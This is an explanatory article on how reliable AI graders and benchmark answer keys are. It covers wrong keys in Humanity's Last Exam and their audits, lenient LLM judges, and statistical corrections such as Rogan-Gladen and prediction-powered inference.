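Asking the same physician to judge the same case twice would help separate inconsistency from lasting differences of opinion, but HealthBench has no such repeats. The inconsistency could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time.

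A simpler check, possible with almost any dataset that has two human labels per item, is to test the grader on the items where people agree. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B label how chatbots respond when a user challenges them. Averaged over four kinds of label, κ was 0.67 between the model and one annotator, and 0.58 between the two annotators. For whether the chatbot kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim, the figures were 0.52 and 0.54. On the 69 responses where both people chose the same one of these four labels, the model matched them on only 31. Alnasser and colleagues take the similar κ values as a sign that the distinction is difficult for anyone, but disagreement between the two people can't explain the model's errors on those responses. When the four labels were merged into two, for keeping or giving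 up the claim, the model matched the people on 85% of the responses where they agreed.

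## Humanity's Last Exam: when the reference answer is wrong

If a grader and an annotator compare answers with the same wrong reference, they can agree on every label and both be wrong. Measuring their agreement would not reveal the error. This became a practical problem with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released in 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini grades the answers, using a prompt that contains the reference answer and an instruction not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer.

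### How the questions got into the exam

In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe how the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. For each question, they supplied a reference answer, or key, and a rationale explaining it. About three quarters of the questions ask for a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

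Before submission, several strong models of the time tried each question: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. An exact-answer question passed only if every model failed, but a multiple-choice question could pass even if one model chose the right option, since that might be a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

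Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored these questions and suggested improvements, which left about 6,000 candidates. Organizers and expert reviewers approved 2,500 of these for the public exam and others for a private set. The reviewers mainly checked whether a question followed the guidelines. The paper's preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), adds that reviewers didn't have to verify a rationale if this would take more than five minutes. A question that takes a specialist an hour could therefore enter the exam even if only its author had worked through it. After the release, Scale AI announced rewards for people who reported major errors.

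### Why screening raises the share of wrong keys

Suppose contributors submit 10,000 questions, and 300 of them (3%) have wrong answer keys. The screening models correctly answer 90% of the 9,700 sound questions, so those are removed and 970 remain. When a model correctly answers a question with a wrong key, its answer doesn't match the key, so the question looks too hard and stays in. If nearly all 300 stay in, they make up about 24% of the remaining 1,270 questions.

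In general, if a share w of the submitted questions have wrong keys and the models fail on a share s of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys after screening is

w / (w + (1 − w) · s)

| Sound questions that the models answer correctly | Sound questions left | Wrong-key questions left | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,700 | 300 | 3% |
| 50% | 4,850 | 300 | 6% |
| 90% | 970 | 300 | 24% |
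| 95% | 485 | 300 | 38% |
| 99% | 97 | 300 | 76% |

Better screening models increase the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because they remove more of the questions with correct keys and hardly any of those with wrong ones. Screening removes a question with a wrong key only if a model makes the same mistake as the question's author or happens to guess the answer in the key.

To cut the share of wrong answer keys from 24% to 5%, the reviewers would have to catch 83% of the wrong keys without rejecting any sound questions. If they caught none, a model that answered all 1,270 questions correctly would score only 76%.

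### FutureHouse's audit and the organizers' reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, an article in The Decoder, reported that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and found that about 29% of the questions had incorrect or misleading answers, judging by the published literature. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

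In reply, the organizers reported that experts who reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule the organizers consider close to FutureHouse's method. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an old paper or basic concept that confirmed the answer but that the others had missed.

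The organizers are right that a single dissenter is a poor standard. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 3% of sound questions, independently of one another, together they will flag about 9% of them. But the single-dissenter rule explains only 7 of the 11 percentage points between 18% and 29%. The organizers' own procedure may also err in the other direction, by keeping flawed questions. In their audits of the whole exam, auditors, organizers and the original author discussed each flagged question until they reached consensus, and the author had a stake in keeping it.

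They also offer two reasons why outside reviewers might reject a sound answer. The first applies only to some multiple-choice questions, which ask for the most plausible option even if no source confirms it outright. The second is that other questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which reviewers can't easily look up. Such an answer may well be right, but if nobody else can check it, users of the exam can't tell it from a wrong one.

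The organizers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the exam as a whole. They had students from leading US universities fully solve a sample of questions, fixed the kinds of problems they found, and repeated the audit on a new sample. Each sample had 200 questions according to the published paper and 300 according to Phan and colleagues. With 200 questions, the 95% interval is about 11% to 21%.

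Even with careful contributors, 15.4% of the questions in the final exam could have wrong keys. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts, or 19%, passed the screening. If every question with a wrong key passed, and later review removed sound and unsound questions at the same rate, wrong-key questions made up about 2.9% of the original attempts (0.154 × 0.19). This estimate is rough because some attempts were probably new versions of earlier questions, and disagreement with a key doesn't prove it wrong.

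The organizers describe 15.4% as in line with other well-known benchmarks, but it matters more than usual on this exam. GPT-5 scored 25.3%, so the share of disputed questions could easily be larger than the difference between two leading models' scores. The organizers plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when errors in the original keep models from scoring higher.

### HLE-Verified: 668 kept, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain

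*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger check that covered all 2,500 questions, examining each one's wording, answer and rationale separately. All the researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those they tested.

In the first stage, outside experts judged whether each part of a question was valid. Several strong models also tried each question eight times, and a model compared their answers with the key. Internal experts then weighed this evidence. They kept a question unchanged only if they judged its wording and answer sound and found no serious ambiguity. This left 668 questions unchanged, or 27% of the exam.

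In the second stage, two independent teams of experts, as well as models, proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable. Internal experts chose or combined the proposals, trying to change as little as possible and preserve what each question tests. They revised 1,143 questions (46%). The remaining 689 (28%) are uncertain because, for example, experts still disagreed or the answer depended on unstated assumptions. Repairs covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so "uncertain" often means only that the team couldn't settle the question.

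"Revised" also doesn't always mean that the key was wrong, since some revisions changed only the rationale, which doesn't affect scores. The published scores can be used to estimate how many questions had a revised problem or answer. For most models, the gain on the whole exam is about 26% of the gain on those questions. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, about 26% of the text-only questions, or roughly 560, had such a revision. Some of these revisions only fixed notation, but 26% is still well above 15.4%, and it leaves out any wrong keys among the uncertain questions.

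The table shows accuracy on text-only questions. The last column is an estimate based on that 26%.

| Model | Whole exam, before | Whole exam, after | Revised questions, before | Revised questions, after | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
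| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

Every model gained 8 to 12 points on the whole exam. The ranking hardly changed, though some gaps between models did, with Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrinking from 7 points to 5. Qwen's gain was one of the smaller ones, so there is no sign that the revision favoured it.

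After revision, most models score much higher on the revised questions than on the others. Grok 4.1, for example, gets 43% of the revised questions right and about 24% of the others. The selection effect would produce this pattern, since a question with a wrong key could pass the screening without being hard. The other questions also include the uncertain ones, whose wrong keys would lower scores. But the same pattern would appear if the revisions had replaced some correct keys with the answers that models tend to give.

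The evidence for the published corrections varies. One correction concerns the dimension of a space in algebraic geometry. The original formula fails for small cases, and the corrected one, n(n+1)/2, follows from a standard calculation that a specialist can repeat.

The other concerns speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes words and a larger target model accepts or rejects them. The question is what acceptance rate to expect in a sanity check where the same model plays both roles. The original answer was "less than 1", because the two roles use slightly different calculations on the hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but a developer who runs the check might still see slightly less. The exam was meant to include knowledge from hands-on work, and a model is likely to give the revised, textbook answer with or without knowledge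 of the hardware.

Zhai and colleagues also found wrong answers in subjects that FutureHouse didn't audit. Of the questions that didn't pass the first stage, 37% in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine had invalid answers.

### Showing people the models' reasons for dissenting

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) used models to decide which labels people should recheck. The items came from 14 benchmarks for fact verifiers, which are models that judge whether a document supports a statement. Like labels for whether an answer is correct, these labels have two possible values and can be wrong.

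Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged 1,749 items and explained their verdicts. At least one model disagreed with the benchmark's label on 40% of the items. Three model judges then checked whether the explanations were complete, coherent and faithful, and Seo and colleagues kept only cases that passed all three checks, which left 344 items. Two people read the model's reasoning on each item and judged whether it was correct and whether anything was debatable. They initially agreed on only 52.4% of the items, so the researchers reviewed many of the disagreements in a second round.

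| Result | Items | Share of the 344 | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's label was wrong | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| The item was ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

When people reached a clear verdict, they agreed with the model in 63% of cases. A model's well-argued disagreement with a label is therefore a good reason to recheck the label, but not to change it automatically.

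Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous items and compared nine models. The table shows the six with the highest scores after the corrections.

| Model | Macro F1, before | Macro F1, after | Rank, before | Rank, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1 | 1 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4 | 3 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5 | 4 |
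| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 81.2 | 6 | 6 |

After the corrections, MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically to verify facts, fell from second to fifth. It was only half a point behind fourth place, but it went from leading o1 to trailing it by more than 4 points.

Part of this change comes from how the researchers found the items. A model that had 73% accuracy on the original labels and disagreed with the label on all 276 wrong or ambiguous items would rise to about 88% after 117 labels were corrected and 159 items were removed. A model with the same original accuracy that had agreed with half of those labels would rise only to about 75%. General language models are likely to have disagreed with most of those labels because they resemble the four used to choose the items. MiniCheck disagreed with fewer.

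On the original labels of the ambiguous items, o1 has a macro F1 of 9.4 and MiniCheck 30.9. Random guessing would do better than either, so these scores mostly reflect the selection of items on which general models disagree with the labels. Seo and colleagues left the four models used to select the items out of the ranking to avoid this bias, but they kept related models, including o1 and the Llama models. The corrections may still be right, and MiniCheck's original rank may have come from learning the benchmarks' mistakes. The change in rank isn't enough to tell whether this or the selection bias caused it.

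### Graders with references that people or models wrote

A benchmark's developers could avoid hiring experts by having a strong model write the reference answers. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, with full solutions, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered the questions, and three experts labelled each of the 1,200 answers. The analysis excludes the 14% of answers on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

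GPT-4 wrote the references that came with MT-Bench. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning, and rewrote those before testing. Even with their errors, the original references had helped GPT-4 grade mathematics in the 2023 study.

Five of the models then served as graders. The table shows each grader's agreement with the experts (Cohen's κ) when it judged single answers using either its own reference answer or one written by a person. It separates questions the grader had answered correctly from those it got wrong.

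| Grader | Answered correctly: own reference | Answered correctly: human reference | Got wrong: own reference | Got wrong: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

When a grader couldn't answer a question, its own reference answer was nearly useless, and GPT-4o did no better with its own reference than with none. All five graders agreed with the experts fairly well when given a human reference. A model that writes its own references will therefore grade worst on the hardest questions, which are the ones that distinguish strong models from each other.

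A reference's correctness matters more than its source. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five graders had an average κ of 0.69 when given human references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o references that people had confirmed were correct. The average fell to 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong, lower than the 0.50 with references for unrelated questions. Graders can easily ignore an irrelevant reference, but a plausible false one leads them to reject correct answers. Sometimes a grader noticed the error and overruled the reference, as some did in *Judging Against the Reference*.

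Krumdick and colleagues conclude that people can check model-written references instead of writing their own. That saves work only on questions the model gets right. GPT-4o got 68% of the finance questions right, so people would still have to write or correct about a third of the references.

The experts in this experiment saw the human-written reference while they labelled the answers. If a reference was wrong, the experts and a grader using it could agree on the same wrong labels. Sharing a reference in this way may partly explain the advantage of human references over confirmed GPT-4o references.

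### Whether corrections move labels toward the models

Wrong labels are likely to be among the items where strong models' answers differ from the reference answers. But if reviewers recheck only those items, every correction moves a label toward a model's answer. Errors that the models share with the original labels remain, and reviewers who wrongly accept a model's answer add new errors in its favour.

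An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A benchmark has 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys. Model A's answers differ from the key on 40 of these, where the model is right, and on 200 questions with correct keys, where it is wrong. Reviewers check all 240 and correct 36 of the 40 wrong keys, but they also wrongly change 20 of the 200 correct keys to match the model's answers. Model B is as accurate as model A, but its mistakes are unrelated to A's and never match a wrong key.

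| | Before the recheck | After the recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | 50 | 34 |
| Model A's score (true accuracy 79%) | 76.0% | 81.6% |
| Model B's score (true accuracy 79%) | about 75% | about 76% |

The recheck removes a third of the wrong keys, but the score gap between two equally good models grows from 1 point to more than 5. Of the 34 wrong keys that remain, 30 match model A's answer. The total number of errors therefore does not reliably show whether the corrections made comparisons fairer.

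HLE-Verified has some protection against this because experts examined every question, not just those on which models dissented, and two teams proposed repairs independently. Models still had a considerable role. They tried every question and proposed repairs, and one of the published prompts assigns a model the role of "final adjudicator" among candidate repairs. Zhai and colleagues state that experts made the final decisions, but they don't report how often the final answer matched a model's proposal. In the study by Seo and colleagues, people saw a model's argument for changing the label but no argument for keeping it, and other models had already removed the weaker arguments. This resembles pre-annotation with a persuasive explanation attached. People rejected the model in 68 cases, so they didn't simply defer to it.

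Experts could measure the drift by solving a random sample of the questions blind, without seeing the old key, the new key or any model's answer. In the invented example, reviewers changed 56 keys, and competent experts working blind would agree with the old key on about 20 of them. If all the changes had been right, the experts would almost never agree with the old key. For HLE-Verified, a random sample of 100 questions with changed answers would give a useful estimate. If blind experts agreed with the new answer on 90 of them, the 95% interval for the agreement rate would be about 83% to 94%.

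The sample should also include questions on which the models agreed with the key, because only these can reveal errors the models share with it. Seo and colleagues did not inspect about 1,050 items on which all four models accepted the label, or about 350 on which a model disagreed but its explanation failed a check. If 2% of these 1,400 labels are wrong, 28 errors remain, and a random sample of 200 would contain about four.

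Such a check takes a lot of time. Krumdick and colleagues needed about an hour to write, clean and verify each finance question with its answer, and questions from Humanity's Last Exam could take longer. Experts working alone can also be wrong, particularly on questions hard enough that a strong model may know more than they do. When a blind expert and a new key disagree, someone has to find out why. In mathematics, a calculation or a computer-checked proof can often settle the disagreement without relying on either the expert or the model. For a question based on someone's unpublished experiment, the only independent test may be to repeat the experiment.

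## Feedback on 366 faulty programs: graders that accept wrong answers

There are many ways to explain a bug in a student's program, so the task has no reference answer and a grader has to work out whether each explanation is right. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues at the National University of Singapore tested 14 language models as graders of this kind of feedback in *Beyond Consensus* (2025). Most accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

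Graders that accept wrong answers overrate weak models and make the gaps between models look smaller. Human labels can be used to correct the scores, but the corrections rest on assumptions that can fail, and a grader can reduce the number of human labels needed only up to a limit.

### What the models and the experts labelled

The programs are 366 incorrect submissions to 69 high-school Python assignments. Each of the 14 models corrected every program and wrote comments on specific lines. All 14 then graded the comments of every model, including their own, as "valid" or "invalid". They saw the assignment, the student's program, the corrected version and the test results, and analyzed each comment before giving a verdict. Human experts labelled all the comments by six of the models:

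| Model | Comments | Invalid | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 911 | 123 | 86.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 873 | 40 | 95.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,230 | 88 | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1,019 | 66 | 93.5% |
| Qwen Coder Plus | 894 | 64 | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 1,046 | 72 | 93.1% |

Only 7.6% of these comments are invalid, so a grader that accepts every comment has a raw agreement of 92.4% with the experts. A grader that accepts 96% of the valid comments and rejects 25% of the invalid ones has a slightly lower raw agreement, 90.6%.

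Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest true negative rate (53.5%) and the lowest true positive rate (83.8%), which average to a balanced accuracy of 68.7%. A grader that rejects less than 25% of invalid comments can't get above 62.5%, even if it accepts every valid one. Jain and colleagues nevertheless present Gemini 2.5 Pro as a strong model that struggles as a grader.

Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rejections may also come from the instructions. The experts counted a comment as valid if it suggested a general improvement to the code or gave redundant information, and 16% of the valid comments are of these two kinds. The graders' prompt asked whether a comment accurately addressed the student's mistake, so a grader that took the prompt literally might reject these comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro also rejected 16% of the valid comments. The match could be a coincidence, but the labels and verdicts are public,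 so anyone can check whether these are the comments it rejected.

### Over-acceptance in other studies

Newer graders still accept wrong answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), four graders accepted 18% to 55% of wrong answers at their default thresholds. These graders give a probability that an answer is correct, so a stricter threshold would catch more errors. But the Qwen, Mistral and Gemma graders needed thresholds between 0.97 and 0.998 to accept only 35% of all answers. At those thresholds, they had rated most of the answers they rejected as probably correct.

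*SLMJury* (2026) reports that its three best small graders made 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers. This is weaker evidence, because the figure also depends on how many of the answers were wrong.

Some graders more often make the opposite error, rejecting correct answers. The grader in *Beyond Case Law* wrongly rejected 12 times as many answers as it wrongly accepted, and most of GPT-4o's errors on VerifierBench's mathematics were also wrong rejections. Evaluators therefore have to measure which error a grader makes more often on each task.

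### Why a majority of lenient graders is still lenient

Jain and colleagues first had the 14 graders vote, counting a comment as valid if at least eight accepted it. This rule rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments.

A majority vote is more accurate than the individual graders only where they are right more than half the time. If each grader catches 25% of invalid comments and their errors are independent, seven or more will reject the same invalid comment only about 4% of the time, so the vote would catch far fewer invalid comments than a single grader does.

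The graders' errors overlapped heavily. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 graders, compared with less than 2% expected if their errors were independent. As Feng and colleagues note, averaging several graders can't remove an error they share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a jury of three language models never beat the most accurate single grader, and on HealthBench the three repeated another grader's errors twice as often as independent graders would have.

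Under the minority veto, a comment counts as invalid if at least four of the 14 graders reject it. If the graders' errors were independent, this rule would have caught 48% of invalid comments. It caught 30.9%, and accepted 95.5% of valid ones.

Jain and colleagues judge each method by its largest error, in percentage points, when estimating the share of valid comments for the six annotated models:

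| Method | Original verdicts | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single grader | 17.6 | – |
| Majority vote | 14.8 | 4.8 |
| Veto by four graders | 4.4 | 2.8 |

The two largest errors are underestimates, so over-acceptance does not explain them. The worst single grader rated Qwen Coder Plus at 75.2%, while the experts rated it at 92.8%. The majority's error of 14.8 points must also be an underestimate, because accepting every answer would overrate GPT-4 by only 13.5 points and the other models by less.

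The majority's estimate was too low because about 9.7% of verdicts were missing or had formatting errors, and any comment without eight readable acceptances counted as invalid. Repairing the formatting cut the share of missing verdicts to 3.5% and the majority's error to 4.8 points. The project page, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, compares the majority's error of 14.8 points before the repairs with the veto's 2.8 points after them, which exaggerates the veto's advantage.

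The veto's small error also depends on the share of comments that are valid. At its overall rates, it wrongly rejects about 250 valid comments and wrongly accepts about 310 invalid ones, so the errors nearly cancel in the total. At the same rates, a model with only 70% valid comments would score 88%. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four using the experts' labels, so a team with weaker models would need new labels to choose its own threshold.

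### Estimating the graders' rates by regression

The next method estimates how lenient each grader is. Let gᵢ be the share of model i's comments that are valid. Grader j should then accept this share of them:

Pᵢⱼ = gᵢ · TPRⱼ + (1 − gᵢ) · (1 − TNRⱼ)

Fourteen models and 14 graders give 196 observed shares and 42 unknowns: one g for each model and two rates for each grader. The regression fits the unknowns to the observed shares and penalizes departures from the human labels, most heavily for the true negative rates.

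Without any human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. Lenient graders judging poor models produce the same shares as stricter graders judging good ones, so the observed shares alone can't distinguish the two cases. Labels for a single model show how lenient each grader is, and with these labels the regression matched the best vote.

With five annotated models, the regression's error fell to 1.2 points, which Jain and colleagues call a twofold improvement over the best vote. However, calibrating on five models leaves only one to test on, so the 1.2 is an average over six tests of one model each, while the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six errors. The regression still seems better. On the unrepaired verdicts, with four or more annotated models, its largest error was smaller than the best vote's, even with the worst choice of calibration models.

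Annotating the comments from five of the models took about 200 person-hours, or 2.4 minutes per comment. Developers could match the regression's average error of about 1.2 points without any graders by labelling a random sample of fewer than 300 of a new model's comments, which would take about 12 hours. At that accuracy, the regression saves work only if developers reuse the calibration labels for about 17 or more new models.

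### Correcting a score with the two rates

The same equation gives the standard correction for a single grader, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. If a share x of a model's answers is correct and the grader accepts a share y, collecting the terms in x gives

y = (1 − TNR) + (TPR + TNR − 1) · x

and solving for x gives the true pass rate:

x = (y + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

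Suppose a grader has a true positive rate of 0.96 and a true negative rate of 0.50, and accepts 80% of a model's answers. The corrected score is (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.96 − 0.50), or about 65%. If two models are right 80% and 60% of the time, the grader accepts 86.8% and 77.6% of their answers, so a true gap of 20 points appears as about 9.

The uncorrected score isn't always too high. Lee and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that it is too high when x is below

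(1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR)

and too low when x is above it. For the grader in the example, the two kinds of error cancel at 92.6%. With rates of 0.96 and 0.25, typical of the Singapore graders, they cancel at 94.9%. Most of the six annotated models are close to that point, so a grader that misses three quarters of the errors can still give them nearly the right score.

The correction magnifies errors when its denominator is small. With rates of 0.96 and 0.25, the denominator is 0.21, so an error of one point in the observed score becomes almost five points in the corrected score. For a model with 1,000 comments, chance variation in the observed score alone makes the corrected score uncertain by about 7 points in either direction. The correction can also give impossible results. If the grader with rates of 0.96 and 0.50 accepted 97% of a model's answers, the corrected score would be 102%.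 That would mean either chance variation in the sample or rates that don't apply to this model.

### When the rates differ between the models judged

The correction can make a comparison between two models less accurate when the grader's error rates differ between them. Suppose models A and B are both right 80% of the time. The grader accepts 96% of correct answers from either model, but it rejects 50% of A's wrong answers and only 30% of B's, perhaps because B's are better written. The observed scores are then 86.8% for A and 90.8% for B. Correcting both with the rates measured on A gives 80% for A and 88.7% for B, which widens the false gap from 4 points to almost 9.

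The Singapore regression also assumes that each grader has the same rates for every model. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and their figures suggest that it isn't quite true. If the veto had its overall rates on GPT-4's comments, it would score them 5.4 points too high. But its largest error for any model was 2.8 points, so its rates on GPT-4's comments must have been different.

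Differences between models can reverse the result of a comparison between them. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key gives the models' true accuracy. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large grades the answers.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
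|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Corrected, same rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Corrected, separate rates for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |

In biology, Gemma is better than Qwen, but the correction with shared rates puts it 33 points behind, and nothing in the interval suggests that the sign is wrong. The grader's TPR + TNR − 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than chance. Using separate rates for each model removes the false certainty, but the interval is then too wide to be useful. A second grader, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same pattern.

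The mathematics result is harder to guard against because the grader's quality did not differ significantly between the two models, so checking the rates would not have revealed the problem. Using the same rates for both models still made one look clearly worse, even though the two were practically equal.

Measuring the rates separately requires human labels for every new model, which is the expense that automated grading was meant to avoid.

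### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference takes a different approach. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and a few trusted measurements. Applied to grading, it measures how far the grader's score is off on a labelled sample, then subtracts that error from the grader's score on everything else. If g is the grader's label and h the human one (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), the estimate is

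x̂ = (average of g over N unlabelled answers) + (average of h − g over n labelled answers)

Suppose the grader accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. People label another 200 answers by the same model, drawn at random, and call 130 correct. The grader accepts 125 of those 130 and 35 of the 70 wrong ones. It therefore accepts 160 of the 200, which is 30 more than people do and overstates the model's accuracy by 15 percentage points. Subtracting 15 points from 80% gives an estimated accuracy of 65%.

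The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, and the squared standard error is

variance of g / N + variance of (h − g) / n

With 10,000 automated labels, the first term is tiny, and the second is small if the grader rarely disagrees with people. If the grader disagrees often, the interval can be wider than one based on the human labels alone.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the automated labels a weight λ:

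x̂ = (average of h over n) + λ · (average of g over N − average of g over n)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. The data determine the best weight, which is about 0.64 in this example. Suppose the 200 labelled answers had been easier than the rest, so that the grader accepted 84% of them and 80% of the others. The original method would lower the human average by 4 points, and the weighted one by about 2.6.

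All the methods give 65% in the example, but their precision differs:

| Method | 95% interval | Human labels needed for the same precision without a grader |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | ± 6.6 points | 200 |
| Correction by the two rates | ± 10.2 points | about 85 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 5.9 points | about 250 |
| The same, with the best weight | ± 5.5 points | about 285 |

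Here, the correction by rates is worse than ignoring the grader, because it uses the human labels only to estimate the two rates and discards the most direct evidence, that people called 65% of a random sample correct. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the correction by rates in large samples. They also show that, for binary labels, its weighted version is as precise as the best possible method.

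Lee and colleagues work out when correcting for a grader's true positive and true negative rates beats using the same human labels directly. If the two rates are equal and automated labels are unlimited, both must be above about 85%. Even at 90%, the correction is better only for models with a true score between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

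But the correction by rates remains valid even if the labelled set has a different share of correct answers than the answers being scored, as long as the grader's rates are the same. Prediction-powered inference is guaranteed to be valid only if the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being scored. Suppose the 200 labelled answers came from an older collection in which only half are correct. The grader would accept about 73% of them, 23 points too many, and prediction-powered inference would give 80% − 23 points = 57% instead of 65%.

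For comparisons between models, that means labelling a sample from each one. In Fiedler's mathematics test, the weighted version then put the difference at −0.9 points, with an interval from −8.4 to +5.9 that includes the true difference. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. When a grader is this poor, the weighted method relies almost entirely on the human labels, so an unrepresentative sample may explain the error.

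The grader must also be independent of the labelled sample. If developers choose a prompt or a voting threshold because it works well on those 200 answers, the measured error will be too small.

### How many human labels a grader can save

In the example, 200 human labels combined with automated labels were as useful as 285 human labels alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it judges, even unlimited automated labels can at most double the value of each human label.

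The theorem has these assumptions:

- Labels are binary, and people label a random sample of the model's answers.
- The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average whatever the model's score and the grader's error rates.
- The grader agrees with the true labels on at least half of the model's answers, but on no larger share than the model gets right.

The first step of the proof shows that no unbiased method beats the weighted version of prediction-powered inference. It multiplies the value of the human labels by at most

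1 / (1 − φ²)

where φ is the correlation between the grader's labels and the true ones. The second step shows that φ² can't exceed one half under the third assumption.

To see why, suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. A grader that is no more accurate than the model makes at least 100 errors. If all 100 errors are wrong answers it accepts, the grader accepts everything and provides no information. In the best case, it rejects all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 correct ones. Only half of its rejections are then right, and the formula gives a factor of 1.8.

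A typical Singapore grader is much closer to the first extreme. With rates of 0.96 and 0.25 and 7.6% of comments invalid, the factor is about 1.06, so 100 human labels would be equivalent to 106. The four-grader veto would raise this only to about 109.

The regression scores a new model without any human labels for that model. The theorem's limit doesn't apply to it because the regression isn't unbiased in the required sense. It relies on the graders' rates carrying over from older models, and its estimates will be off if they don't.

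Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, by grading one model's answers against another's. The factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it stayed below 2 for all six models. Letting the grader give probabilities helped a little, raising the factor slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B too.

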